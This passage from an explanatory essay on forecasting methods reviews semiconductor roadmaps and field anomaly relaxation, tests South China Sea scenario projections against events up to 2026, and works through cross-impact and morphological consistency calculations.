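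The roadmap was slow to lower its projections of clock frequency. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) explains that the ITRS cut its assumed yearly growth in clock frequency from 17 per cent to 8 per cent in 2007, when it accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip. The ITRS then expected to cut the rate to 4 per cent. Over 15 years, 17 per cent growth multiplies frequency by 10.5, 8 per cent by 3.2 and 4 per cent by 1.8.

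Kahng explained in a footnote that actual frequencies were already flattening at the time of the 2007 revision, but the group felt that a target of no growth would "stall device and circuit innovation" that other products needed. The 8 per cent target was therefore partly an incentive, and it would be unfair to judge it as the group's honest forecast.

Manufacturers had more ways around the obstacles to increasing transistor density. A standard rule of optics implied that the ultraviolet light they used could not print features much smaller than 69 nanometres. Engineers distorted the printing masks to cancel out the blur, and Markov reports that by 2014 they had extended the same light to the 14-nanometre generation. Extra transistors were also useful even when clock speeds stopped rising, because designers could divide work among several slower processors on one chip or leave some transistors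 switched off at any given time.

The density models still needed correcting. Kahng's group had assumed in 2009 that a server processor would stay at 260 square millimetres, but by 2012 or 2013 some had grown to about 530. A count of transistors per chip would have hidden this error, since a bigger chip holds more transistors. *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* describes further changes in the 2013 edition, including density formulas rewritten to allow for FinFETs.

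The names of chip generations are an even worse guide to whether the industry kept to the roadmap. The 2001 edition scheduled the 22-nanometre generation for 2016, but by then companies were already selling chips labelled 16 and 14 nanometres. That would put the industry well ahead of schedule, except that the names no longer matched any one measurement on the chip. The P100 was slightly behind schedule in transistor density.

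### Targets that come true because people believe them

If the makers of printing machines, chemicals and chips all prepare for a new generation of chips in 2007, it may arrive in 2007 because they agreed on the date, much as a train may arrive on time because its driver tried to keep to the timetable. Meeting the date therefore doesn't prove that the people who wrote the roadmap can predict the future.

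The ITRS gave people many reasons to keep to its schedule. More than half of the volunteers behind the 2001 edition worked for chip makers, which would have to meet the targets. Kahng writes that the roadmap directly influenced how governments and industry groups spent research money. *Coordinating efforts to optimize next-generation kidney replacement therapies*, a medical paper, calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy because it persuaded investors to keep paying for the breakthroughs it required.

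The accuracy of the density target is therefore weak evidence of forecasting skill. It may be better evidence that the roadmap was useful, but density had been rising quickly for decades before 1992, and competition might have kept it rising without a shared plan.

A roadmap can also change events in ways that make it less accurate. The 2001 edition notes that companies often tried to beat the roadmap's dates, which quickly made parts of it obsolete. The shift from a three-year to a two-year cycle in the 1990s, soon after the first national roadmaps, fits this account but doesn't prove it, because demand for personal computers was also growing fast.

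A warning can also help prevent what it predicts. In 1999 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors described a "red brick wall" of unsolved problems that could stop chips from shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 it said the industry might hit the wall as early as 2003. Chips kept shrinking, either because the roadmap was too pessimistic or because its warning drew money and engineers to the right problems. The outcome alone is not enough to tell which.

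The clock targets show the limits of the self-fulfilling effect. The same companies read them in the same document as the density targets. Agreement could help suppliers work to the same date, but it could not remove the heat from a 28.8 GHz chip. A fair test of a roadmap's foresight would concentrate on targets that the people involved had little power to make come true, and judging by clock frequency, the ITRS did badly.

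Its IEEE successor is too recent to test over 15 years, but one early forecast can be checked. EDACafe (2020), a news site for chip designers, quoted its authors as expecting the industry to begin moving after 2022 from FinFETs to gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely. Samsung began producing such chips in mid-2022, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC followed in late 2025. The timing was about right, but this forecast was much easier than the 2001 targets because it was only a few years ahead and concerned products that companies were already developing.

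### Roadmaps in other fields

Roadmaps for less mature technologies have had less to extrapolate from. Markov notes that in 2004 an American roadmap for quantum computing forecast 50 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, by 2012. IBM announced a 50-qubit processor in late 2017. Markov blames this kind of optimism on planners who assume technical solutions long before anyone has developed and tested them.

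The speakers who presented NASA's 1963 chart thought a real lunar base would come in the second half of the 1970s, but nobody has built one yet. They also said that crewed flights to Mars or Venus would probably come after 1980. That is still correct, but it shows little foresight because even a first flight in 2080 would fit the prediction.

These two cases cannot be used to estimate how often roadmaps fail, because writers tend to remember the striking misses. They do suggest that the semiconductor roadmaps had unusual advantages. The chip industry had decades of steady data, customers ready to pay for each improvement, and a few large companies able to act on a shared plan. A roadmap for fusion power or a lunar base has none of these, so the success of Moore's law is not a reason for confidence in it.

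*Agile Roadmapping*, a paper on technology foresight, recommends keeping the evidence on a roadmap separate from the plan people later build on it, and revising both repeatedly. This would help with the confusion over targets. If the ITRS had printed one row for the clock frequency the industry needed and another for the frequency its authors expected, readers would not have had to guess how much of the 8 per cent was encouragement.

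### Adding branches and trigger points

Some planners have tried to put more than one future on a roadmap. In 1973 the space division of General Electric described a chart that included risks, alternatives and trigger points, which are events or measurements that prompt managers to change course. In 2000 Gary DeGregorio of Motorola described a roadmap with a separate row for each business scenario, showing the technologies that each would need. It showed the near future year by year and the distant future as a single block, so planners did not have to invent detail.

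Lucent Technologies, an American telecoms company, added a risk roadmap, which Albright and Kappel described in 2003. Its planners estimated the probability that each major assumption would fail and combined that probability with the damage the failure would do. They placed market risks on the timeline at the point when they expected to learn whether the assumption was right.

Suppose the van company learns that the northern cities will vote on the diesel ban in June 2029. It can draw two branches from that point, using the new battery if the ban passes and an ordinary battery with a heater if it fails. These branches are useful because the vote comes three months before the company has to choose. If the cities vote in 2030 instead, the company has to commit before it knows the result, and it could keep both branches open only by paying to develop both vans.

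Branches also multiply, as configurations do in an array, and each version of the plan needs its own deadlines and budget. Few companies can afford to prepare for them all, so planners must decide which branches to fund and which to simply check on a set date. Kerr and Phaal write that even Lucent's simpler risk roadmap remains rare.

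## Coyle's appraisal and regional projections, 1994 to 2026

Between 1994 and 1996, Geoff Coyle and four colleagues published three articles in the journal *Futures*, as successive phases of an attempt to validate field anomaly relaxation (FAR). Coyle taught at the Royal Military College of Science and was a British pioneer of system dynamics, the computer modelling of feedback in organisations and economies. Two of the articles projected futures for parts of Asia and the Pacific, where much has changed since.

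### Three trials of the method

Coyle, Crawshay and Sutton reviewed FAR in *Futures assessment by field anomaly relaxation* (1994) and tried it on political developments in Europe. Coyle and McGlone followed with *Projecting scenarios for South-East Asia and the South-West Pacific* (1995). Coyle and Yong then developed four main scenarios for a single disputed sea in *A scenario projection for the South China Sea* (1996).

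The second trial covered a region that ranged from Indonesia, with nearly 200 million people, to island states with about 10,000. Planners must either use a sector such as "the economy" to describe all of these countries at once or give each important country its own sector, which soon takes them past the six or seven that Rhyne recommended. The South China Sea is an easier subject in this respect because fewer governments are involved, and they are arguing over the same reefs and waters.

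The three articles' abstracts give the subjects and conclusions but omit the sectors, the numbers of configurations, the pairs the teams struck out and any weaknesses the authors admitted. Checking the projections properly would require the arrays themselves. Coyle's version of the method is easier to examine because Coyle also wrote a teaching chapter about it.

### What Coyle changed

Coyle's chapter *Morphological Forecasting* keeps Rhyne's four steps but gives much more advice on carrying them out. It treats the sector/factor array as Zwicky's box under a new name, which may be why later guides trace FAR to Zwicky, contrary to Rhyne's own account.

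Coyle described the array as "filing space" for every plausible possibility. The factors in a sector should differ in kind as well as in degree, so a sector for economic growth needs more than a scale from high to low. The team may need several attempts to build a good array, and Coyle wanted the analyst to play devil's advocate during the process.

One of Coyle's rules is that an array has a fundamental flaw if none of its configurations describes the present. Planners can check this quickly. Suppose a team studying a country's politics offers only "democracy" and "military rule" as factors, but the country has an elected president whom the generals can overrule. The team cannot describe today's situation, so it has little hope of describing next year's. The check finds only gaps that already show, so an array can pass it and still have no place for something new.

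Coyle also objected to teams removing anomalies while sitting round a computer, because they tend "for some reason" not to discuss whole patterns thoroughly. He wanted the team to debate the patterns round a table for as long as necessary. Meanwhile, the analyst records the decisions and uses software to remove the rejected configurations and print the rest. If the team later finds that it removed something wrongly, a record of who objected and why makes it much easier to restore.

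The only evidence Coyle offered for this preference was experience. The preference is sensible, because much depends on each judgement and a person clicking through hundreds of pairs alone may give each only a few seconds. But in a debate, a senior officer who calls something impossible may settle the matter for everyone. The team could reduce that risk by having members judge the pairs separately and then discussing only those on which they differ.

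For the last step, Coyle pictured the futures tree as a system of river channels with the present at the bottom. This image suits the purpose better than a tree because channels, unlike branches, can rejoin. A country might reach the same depression through a war or a banking collapse, and a planner who draws these as separate branches may not notice that the same preparations would serve for both.

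At this stage, Coyle asked whether one could see one world leading to another. Asking this about every ordered pair of the 46 clusters in Duczynski's Australian study would take 2,070 judgements (46 × 45), so planners instead move notes around and look for likely neighbours. Coyle allowed about a week for this, with sessions at the board separated by other work while the ideas settled.

A complete cycle should take about 20 person-weeks, or four weeks for a team of five. Most of that effort goes into thinking about the array, the whole patterns and the paths. If five people each spent a minute on every one of the 525 pairs in an array of seven sectors with five factors each, the judging would take only a little over one person-week. Coyle thought a second cycle might be necessary and would need somewhat less effort than the first. Rhyne was stricter, and the daemon.be guide quotes the view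 that "at least two cycles are needed". By that standard the method takes closer to 40 person-weeks than to 20, which may help explain why few organisations adopted it.

### The two-day version

Coyle knew that many clients would not wait months, so he devised a simplified form of the method that takes about two days. Planners pick out a few configurations they find believable and link them, instead of removing every inconsistency and seeing what remains.

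Suppose a shipping insurer wants to think about the South China Sea in 2036. Its staff draw up a small array:

| Sector | Factors |
|---|---|
| Encounters between ships | rare; frequent but without shooting; armed clashes |
| Building on reefs | halted; continuing |
| Role of the United States | withdrawing; treaty ally of the Philippines; fighting |
| Code of conduct | none; non-binding; binding |

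This gives 3 × 2 × 3 × 3, or 54, configurations. The staff find the one that describes 2026 (frequent encounters, continuing construction, an American treaty and no code). They describe it in five to ten words on a sticky note, such as "water cannon and reef building, but no shooting", and put the note at the bottom of a whiteboard. Coyle told planners not to label this note "status quo".

Next they choose at least two believable configurations for 2036 and rank them from worst to best. The worst might be a war that the United States has joined. The best might be a binding code with few encounters and no more construction. A third might have few encounters because the Americans have withdrawn and China's neighbours have stopped resisting. Coyle warned that a future ranked between the worst and the best need not lie halfway between them. For example, the insurer may consider the third future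 fairly good because cargo ships would sail undisturbed, while a government in Manila would probably put it near the bottom.

If time allows, the staff add some intermediate states. For example, one armed clash, with the Americans not yet involved, could lead to the war or frighten both governments into signing the code. Coyle expected six to eight notes to connect easily into timelines, and advised planners to reconsider their choices if the notes did not.

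The shortcut would take five people two person-weeks, a tenth of the full effort. Coyle called it "quick and dirty", but reported that it had worked better than might be expected and was certainly better than not thinking about the future. Its main weakness is that eight notes would represent only 15 per cent of the insurer's 54 configurations, and nobody would have rejected the other 46. If one of those 46 came about, the insurer could not tell whether its staff had thought it impossible or had never considered it. Kahn and Wiener's eight worlds have the same defect, which the full version of FAR is designed largely to avoid.

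### What Coyle meant by validation

The three articles concluded that FAR was a powerful method because it had produced usable scenarios. Coyle may have found this conclusion natural, since system dynamics modellers often call a model valid if it is soundly built and suits its purpose. It means that a team could follow the procedure and produce coherent futures a planner could use, even though Rhyne admitted that the procedure was difficult to explain.

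Neither study shows whether its futures were any good. In 1996, Coyle and Yong had no later events to compare their scenarios with. The European team had the same problem if it projected forward from the early 1990s. If it instead looked back at the fall of communism, it already knew the outcome, which would have made it easy to include the right factors.

Usability is also a low standard, since competent writers can produce usable scenarios with a two-by-two matrix in a few days. A harder test would be to have two teams work separately on the same region. If they chose different sectors and struck out different pairs, that would show that the results depended more on the team than on the method. In another test, half the planners would use the array and half would use only a list of drivers, and outsiders would compare the results without knowing which was which.

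Projections can still be checked against events decades later if someone keeps the documents. Schoemaker (2020) reviewed, with hindsight, four scenarios for South Africa after apartheid that planners had written in 1992. Without such a review, readers may take the word "validated" in a stronger sense than was intended. For example, a daemon.be essay on cybersecurity credits Coyle and Yong with having validated FAR, which a reader could easily take to mean that the South China Sea turned out as they projected.

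### A network of futures for a media company

*A Network-Based Futures Method for Strategic Business Planning* (Powell and Coyle, 1997) adapted FAR for companies and cited later events as evidence. It treated the future as a network of states. Unlike a tree, in which paths lead only outward, a network lets a business move from one state to another and back, as when a company sells a division and later buys a similar one.

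Powell's companion article, *An application of a network-based futures method to strategic business planning* (1997), describes a medium-sized advertising and media company whose main uncertainties were where to locate and who should own its shares. The analysis showed that the company had less freedom than its managers had believed. Moving to central London was consistent only with selling so many shares that the owners would in effect leave the business. A more attractive option was to sell a majority or minority stake, move to a single site and keep a front office in London.

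The article cites developments after Powell reported the results as confirmation that the method was valid. The analysis had ruled out the owners moving to central London and keeping their shares, and this could have proved wrong. But the company had received the analysis and may have followed its advice, in which case the outcome shows only that the managers were persuaded. The time between the report and the article was also short, so the case is little evidence of how well the method projects ten or twenty years ahead.

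Location and ownership are also the company's choices, whereas the sectors in Duczynski's study were all outside the planners' control. Powell's network therefore mixes strategy with scenario. This helps a client see which decisions are compatible, but makes the result harder to judge as a description of the outside world. Work on the approach continued with *Generating networks for strategic planning by successive key factor modification* (2001), which again presents the future as a network of states.

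### How few others used it

In 2000 Duczynski found "little evidence" of FAR in use outside the publications of Coyle and co-authors. The list contains five items by Coyle, dated 1984 to 1997, and one 1984 article by two other writers. Adding Coyle's study with McGlone and also Powell's case makes the list longer but brings in few new people.

Defence staffs and companies may have used FAR privately, as organisations often do with scenarios, but almost all the published verdicts came from people who had chosen the method and spent months on it. They were well placed to describe how it worked, but a sceptic would want to hear from a team that tried it and gave up. Such a team had little reason to write an article after spending 20 person-weeks on a study and getting nothing useful from it.

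### South-East Asia after the 1997 crisis

Events soon severely tested any projection for South-East Asia made in 1995. On 2 July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, and financial panic spread to its neighbours. Indonesia's economy, which had grown by nearly 8 per cent in 1996, shrank by about 13 per cent in 1998. President Suharto, who had ruled for three decades, resigned on 21 May 1998. Indonesians voted in a free election in June 1999. In August the people of East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied since 1975, voted for independence, and an Australian-led force intervened after the violence that followed.

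An array passed the first part of the three-question test only if it could represent these events. Coyle's own example of growth that is "high, low, stagnant and so on" shows how easily an array could fail. If those three were the only factors, a checker would have to classify a 13 per cent contraction as "stagnant" and could then report that the array covered the crisis. It would be fairer to report that the array had no factor for a collapse.

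A single economic sector would also be a problem, because one code for the whole region could not record different outcomes in different countries. In 1998 the Philippine economy barely shrank while Indonesia's collapsed, and Malaysia's prime minister stayed in office while Suharto lost power. Coyle and McGlone could have recorded Suharto's fall by giving Indonesia its own sectors, but that would have left less room for the other countries.

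The pairwise filter was the next step that could go wrong. Within two years of the currency crisis, Indonesia had both economic collapse and a move to democracy, but a careful team in 1995 might well have judged the two incompatible, reasoning that hungry crowds would lead the army to intervene. Marking that pair as incompatible would have removed every configuration resembling the country in 1999.

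Planners can also miss abrupt changes when they draw the paths. If they arrange factors so that similar ones are neighbours, they will tend to connect a boom to slower growth, slower growth to stagnation, and stagnation to recession. Indonesia went from boom to collapse in little more than a year. A tree that allowed only one step at a time would have included both states but not the direct route between them.

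The 1995 study's abstract does not show which of these mistakes, if any, the study made. Scenario titles would not help much either, since a future called "instability" would seem to fit the 1998 crisis but would fit a border war equally well. To count the crisis as covered, a checker would need to find a configuration that included the collapse and confirm that the team had kept it.

Writers after 1997 did not have this difficulty. The Nautilus Institute's *Asian Environmental Scenarios Roundtable Geneva 1999* (1999) started from the economic crisis and produced two scenarios for Asia that differed in how countries responded to it. This was reasonable for a short exercise, whose organisers admitted that the results were sketchy. Planners anywhere are likely to build their scenarios around the latest shock, and old scenarios should get no credit for including an upheaval that had already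 begun when they were written.

### The South China Sea from 1996 to 2026

The South China Sea dispute that Coyle and Yong studied is still unresolved. China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei all claim parts of the sea or its islands, as they did in 1996. Yuan, Behm and Campbell (2025), in *How China Sees the South China Sea*, find that China's claims have stayed largely consistent since 1949, although it has pressed them more assertively in recent years. They add that outside countries' involvement has not settled the dispute or reversed China's growing military advantage.

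A guess in 1996 that the dispute would continue without a settlement or a war would have been right for thirty years. Coyle's rule makes an analyst almost certain to include this outcome, because an array that contains today's situation also covers a future in which the main conditions stay the same. Coyle and Yong should therefore get little credit if one of their four scenarios described continuing deadlock, and the changes since 1996 are a better test of their work.

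Construction on the reefs is one of the largest changes in the South China Sea. In early 1995 the Philippines discovered that China had put up a few structures on stilts at Mischief Reef. By 2016 China had turned the reef into an artificial island with an airfield. A factor worded "China occupies disputed reefs" would cover both situations, so someone checking the projection would find no change. The factor would have to distinguish outposts from air bases to show whether the planners had considered an air base.

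On 12 July 2016 an international tribunal ruled in favour of the Philippines and found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea. Beijing rejected the ruling. The treaty that made the case possible, the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, had come into force in November 1994, so a team working in 1996 could reasonably have included a legal ruling. Whether it did would depend on whether it had a sector for law, or at least for how the claimants tried to settle their differences.

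Rodrigo Duterte, who had become president of the Philippines less than two weeks before the ruling, chose not to press it and sought better relations with Beijing. Most planners would have expected a legal victory to make Manila bolder. If they had struck out the pair "ruling favours the Philippines" and "Philippines moves closer to China", they would have excluded what actually happened in late 2016. Manila changed direction again after Ferdinand Marcos Jr took office in 2022.

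The present situation includes other combinations that look like anomalies. Su Mon and Buenaventura (2026), in *Q&A*, an analysis for the conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED, counted these events in the South China Sea between 1 January 2025 and 27 May 2026:

| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Military exercises, including patrols to assert freedom of navigation | 176 |
| Movements of forces, including land reclamation | 134 |
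| Harassment, such as chasing or blocking a vessel | 56 |
| Confrontations, such as the use of water cannon or boarding | 16 |
| Deliberate collisions or contact causing damage | 3 |

The last three rows total 75 incidents, or more than four a month. Over the same period, China and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) were negotiating a code of conduct and had reportedly agreed on about 70 per cent of the draft. Regular harassment could continue alongside this progress because the governments had left the hardest questions until last, including which waters the code would cover and whether it would be binding. A planner might have considered near-agreement and regular harassment incompatible.

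The Philippines also counts China among its top trading partners. In May 2026 the United States nevertheless test-launched a Tomahawk missile there for the first time, from a launcher whose missiles could reach mainland China. Planners who rule out the combination of "close trade" and "military confrontation" are making a common assumption about international politics, but here it would have made them discard the future that occurred.

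ACLED's maritime coverage began only in June 2026, so the table cannot show whether incidents were more common than in 1996, but Su Mon and Buenaventura judge that coercion short of armed conflict has increased. They consider open war unlikely, but warn that one death could bring in the United States through its defence treaty with Manila.

We can't judge from this how well Coyle and Yong's four scenarios matched events. Someone with the array could code the situations after the 2016 ruling and in mid-2026, look for both among the surviving configurations, and see whether any path on the tree led from the first to the second. The 2026 situation should be harder to find because its code has to combine talks, harassment, trade and missiles.

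### A later array of 65,536 combinations

In 2023 a researcher at Charles University in Prague applied morphological analysis to the same dispute. The sectors in Lavengood (2023), *Examining the South China Sea Dispute With Morphological Analysis*, were:

- China's political stability
- China's economic stability
- relations between China and Taiwan
- the cohesion of ASEAN
- ASEAN's feelings towards China
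- the diplomacy of countries outside the region
- the ability of those countries to project military power
- island building

Eight sectors with four factors each give 4⁸, or 65,536 configurations, the total Lavengood reports. This is more than four times the size of Duczynski's array. Comparing the factors in pairs would take 448 judgements (28 pairs of sectors × 16 pairs of factors).

Lavengood examined hundreds of the surviving combinations and developed three scenarios. In one, China dominates the sea; in another, political unrest in China affects the dispute; and in the third, the dispute stagnates. Much of the remaining material resembled the third scenario. Lavengood concluded that the governments had become entrenched in their positions and had few alternatives short of a direct confrontation that none of them wanted.

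That reading of the dispute is believable, but the number of similar configurations is weak support for it. As with SRI's fifty histories, the count depends on how the planner divides the factors. If three of the four factors for China's political stability describe fairly calm conditions, China is fairly calm in three-quarters of the original array. The remaining configurations also reflect what one analyst considered plausible in 2023, when the dispute had already been deadlocked for decades.

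Much of what ACLED describes in 2026 would fit under these headings. Island building would include China's resumed construction at Antelope Reef, where it could build a 2.7-kilometre runway, and Vietnam's expanded building across 21 features. The Philippines' military agreements with Japan, New Zealand, Canada and France would count as outside involvement.

Other things are harder to record because the array has no sector for law or for clashes between ships, which are what most people would want to know about. The Philippines has no sector of its own either, so a checker would have to record its hostility to China under the feelings of ASEAN as a whole, which includes members that depend on Chinese trade and have no claim in the sea. Such an average would make it hard to see the Philippines' turn to Beijing under Duterte and away from it under Marcos.

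Events so far fit both the stagnation scenario and the first scenario. No government has given up its claims, and the talks are still stuck on the old questions, but China is also steadily building the bases it would need to dominate the sea. Lavengood did not say which factors separated stagnation from slow domination, such as how many new runways China could build before one became the other, so readers can't decide between the two scenarios. Morphological analysis also stops at the list of consistent combinations. Without a futures tree, nobody can check whether the study expected one situation to lead to the other.

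A single dated story can be easier to check against events. In *How Beijing might rule the South China Sea within a decade*, Matthews and Bland (2025) imagine a Chinese nuclear-powered aircraft carrier arriving in Manila to a warm welcome on 14 September 2035, for the fifth in a series of summits between the two countries. They call this backcasting, although they start from a future they want governments to avoid. They offer the story as speculation, and almost every detail is likely to be wrong. Even so, anyone will be able to see in 2035 whether the Philippines has accepted Chinese control, whereas it would be harder to tell whether a scenario called "stagnation" had happened.

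## Computing which futures are consistent, 1968 to 2026

Coyle wanted planners to argue about combinations round a table and use the computer mainly to keep records. From 1968, other researchers wrote programs that took experts' judgements about pairs of events or conditions and calculated which complete futures were consistent with those judgements.

### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, two American forecasters, devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to work out how events might change one another's probabilities. In *Cross-Impact Method*, Gordon (1994) recalls that it began as a card game called Future, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see which other events had become more or less likely.

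In 1968 Gordon and a colleague, Hayward, programmed the game at the University of California, Los Angeles. The program took the events in random order, used a random number to decide whether each one occurred, and adjusted the chances of the others. It played the whole game many times, and the share of games in which an event occurred became its new probability.

Later versions adjusted the odds. An event with a 25 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. If experts think a second event would raise the chance to 60 per cent, or odds of 1.5, the second event multiplies the odds by 4.5. Odds can rise without limit, so the probability never passes 100 per cent, however many events push it up.

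Gordon's sample study covers five events that might affect the chemical industry by 2000. When he assumed that chemists would certainly do much of their research on computers, the chance of declining returns from conventional research fell from 20 to 13 per cent. A company could test the effects of a new policy in the same way.

### How estimates can break the rules of probability

Suppose experts see a 50 per cent chance that a city will build a tram line by 2040 and a 60 per cent chance that it will ban cars from the centre. In 100 imagined futures, the tram appears in 50 and the ban in 60, so between 10 and 50 futures must contain both. If the city bans cars, the chance of a tram must therefore lie between 10/60 and 50/60, or 17 and 83 per cent. Gordon derives these limits from the same two probabilities.

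If the experts answer 75 per cent, the chances of all four outcomes follow:

| | Cars banned | Cars allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tram** | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| **No tram** | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| **Total** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

If they answer 90 per cent, the top left cell becomes 54 per cent and the cell beside it would have to be minus 4 per cent. A probability can't be negative, so the experts must change at least one of their three estimates. Gordon considers such corrections one of the main benefits of the exercise.

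Estimates can stay within these limits and still contradict each other. Gordon's chemical example gives a 15 per cent chance of sixfold growth in the use of plastics and a 20 per cent chance of more government intervention. If plastics grow, intervention has a 30 per cent chance, so the chance of both is 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 per cent. But if the government intervenes, plastics have only a 10 per cent chance of growing, so the chance of both is 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 per cent, when the two results should be equal.

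The experts in such a case are probably thinking about causes. More plastic may provoke regulation, and regulation may discourage plastic. Both can be true of causes but not of conditional probabilities, because if the first event makes the second more likely, learning that the second has happened must also make the first more likely. In *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis*, Jackson and Lawton (1976) set out the requirements that a set of estimates must meet and expressed misgivings about how practitioners were using the method.

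The work is also tedious, because ten events need 90 conditional estimates and forty need 1,560. Gordon remarks that "the chances for falling asleep before completion are high" and concedes that nobody has proved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than simple ones.

### Godet's toolkit

The French economist Michel Godet made cross-impact analysis the last stage of a longer procedure. Planners first list the variables in a system and rate how strongly each influences the others, to find the ones that drive the rest. They then study what the main actors want and can do. Next they use morphological analysis to combine hypotheses about the key variables, and exclude incompatible combinations.

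The Millennium Project's *Structural Analysis* describes a method called SMIC Prob-Expert, in which experts estimate the probability of each hypothesis alone and in combination with each of the others. Planners use these estimates to calculate the probability of every scenario, then choose among the most probable. When the estimates contradict one another, the software searches for a set of scenario probabilities that obeys the rules of probability and stays as close as possible to the experts' estimates.

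Morphological analysis supplies the candidate scenarios and SMIC ranks them. The number of hypotheses has to be small, because six true-or-false hypotheses already produce 2⁶, or 64, scenarios. *Morphological Analysis*, from the French futures organisation Futuribles, presents the morphological step as a way to build scenarios in its own right.

Ranking scenarios by probability shows planners how much they leave out. If the three most probable of 64 have probabilities of 20, 15 and 10 per cent, they total 45 per cent, so by the experts' own estimates the future will more likely than not fall outside those three. Planners who write four stories without probabilities get no such warning. But the total is only as good as the estimates behind it, and Godet's early studies covered long periods. One, begun in 1974 for the Paris airport authority, dealt with events that might affect air traffic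 up to 1990.

### Ritchey's cross-consistency matrix

In the early 1990s, Tom Ritchey and colleagues at the Swedish Defence Research Agency began extending a technique for classifying things into types, so that they could study problems that nobody could sensibly quantify. Ritchey (2009) admits in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* that they thought the method was new until they found that Zwicky had invented it in the 1940s. They called it general morphological analysis and had software for it in 1995.

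Its central tool, the cross-consistency matrix, works much like FAR's pairwise filter. A model of how well Swedish rescue services were prepared for chemical accidents had five sectors and 768 configurations, but only 144 pairs to judge.

Rhyne and Zwicky allowed only "possible" and "impossible" as answers. Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, adds a middle grade for pairs that are possible but doubtful, which would have suited the five pairs that Duczynski's group marked "yes/no". Groups also record why they object to a pair:

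- A **logical** inconsistency is a contradiction in terms. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, a policy of giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicted one of building only in the largest cities.
- An **empirical** inconsistency conflicts with what people know about the world. A strategy of preventing the hazard altogether doesn't work for earthquakes, although better buildings can reduce the damage.
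- A **normative** inconsistency is a combination that people consider unwise or wrong. Fire chiefs objected to giving specialised equipment to crews without the training to use it, though they agreed that it could be done.

The distinction matters a great deal for scenarios because the future may contain combinations that planners disapprove of. A rescue service can refuse to buy equipment for untrained crews, but a group that strikes out pairs on normative grounds when describing the outside world will needlessly exclude possible futures. If the group labels those pairs separately, a later user can restore them without reconsidering the others.

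Ritchey also warns against excluding a pair because of some third condition. For example, a group might decide that expensive fuel rules out busy roads because its members are picturing a recession. The recession, not the fuel price, would empty the roads, and in a boom expensive fuel and busy roads could occur together. Ritchey therefore wants groups to ask whether two sectors limit each other directly before judging any pairs between them.

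According to Ritchey, 1 to 10 per cent of configurations usually survive, and more do in models of the distant future, where it is hard to rule much out with confidence. Duczynski's 2.8 per cent is within that range, but Rhyne's one in a thousand is far below it, which suggests that Rhyne's groups may have excluded too much.

### Matching strategies to conditions

Once a group has judged the pairs, a user can fix one or more factors, and the software uses the surviving configurations to show every factor in the other sectors that remains possible. Ritchey calls the result a laboratory.

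One study for the Swedish armed forces used a table with battlefield situations at one end and weapons systems at the other. The five sectors between them, including penetration and the time a weapon took to have an effect, described both what a situation required and what a weapon could do. An officer could choose a situation and see which weapons suited it, or choose two weapons and see which situations they could handle.

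A company could do the same with strategies and market conditions. If one strategy fits nine of twelve conditions and another fits two, that is useful to know even when the company can't tell which condition is most likely. But the software only works out what follows from its users' judgements. In a model of climate and conflict, for example, the Baltic region coped better with severe warming than southern Europe because the group had judged the pairs that way.

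The method has no equivalent of FAR's futures tree. The matrix records whether two conditions can exist together, and Ritchey (2022) stresses in *General Morphological Analysis* that it takes no account of direction or causality. The Swedish officer could see which weapon suited a situation, but not whether that situation could develop from the present one, or what would happen on the way. Planners could add a tree by hand, but they would also have to judge how one configuration could turn into another.

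### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published a full description in 2006. The method keeps the directed influences of cross-impact analysis but uses no probabilities. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics, which needs only addition and comparison.

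Experts score how strongly each factor promotes or hinders each factor in the other sectors, usually from −3 to +3. To test a configuration, the analyst adds up the influences on every factor. If a, b and so on are the factors chosen in the other sectors, the sum for a factor x is

S(x) = C(a → x) + C(b → x) + …

where C is the experts' score for each influence. The configuration is consistent if, in every sector, the chosen factor has the highest sum. Ties are allowed.

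Suppose an island council uses three sectors with two factors each: visitors, ferries and housing. Its experts agree on these scores, with each row showing the influence of one factor on the others:

| | Many visitors | Few visitors | Frequent ferries | Rare ferries | Expensive housing | Cheap housing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Many visitors** | | | +2 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| **Few visitors** | | | −2 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
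| **Frequent ferries** | +3 | −3 | | | +1 | −1 |
| **Rare ferries** | −3 | +3 | | | −1 | +1 |
| **Expensive housing** | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | | |
| **Cheap housing** | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | | |

Ferries bring visitors, who help pay for the ferries. Both push up housing prices, which puts off some visitors and makes it harder for ferry crews to live on the island.

The council tests a busy island with expensive housing, and then the same island with cheap housing:

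| Configuration | Sector | Sum for chosen factor | Sum for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many, frequent, expensive** | Visitors | 3 − 1 = +2 | −2 |
| | Ferries | 2 − 1 = +1 | −1 |
| | Housing | 2 + 1 = +3 | −3 |
| **Many, frequent, cheap** | Visitors | 3 + 1 = +4 | −4 |
| | Ferries | 2 + 1 = +3 | −3 |
| | Housing | −2 − 1 = −3 | +3 |

The busy island with expensive housing is consistent, because the chosen factor has the higher sum in all three sectors. With cheap housing it is inconsistent, because visitors and ferries both push prices up, giving expensive housing a sum 6 points higher than cheap housing. The only other consistent configuration of the eight has few visitors, rare ferries and cheap housing.

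A pairwise filter would probably give a different result. Few people would call cheap housing impossible on a busy island, so planners using FAR would keep that configuration. Cross-impact balance analysis rules it out because the experts' scores favour a different outcome. The method can also keep a pair in which one state works against the other. Expensive housing deters visitors, but the island can still be busy if frequent ferries attract more visitors than the housing deters.

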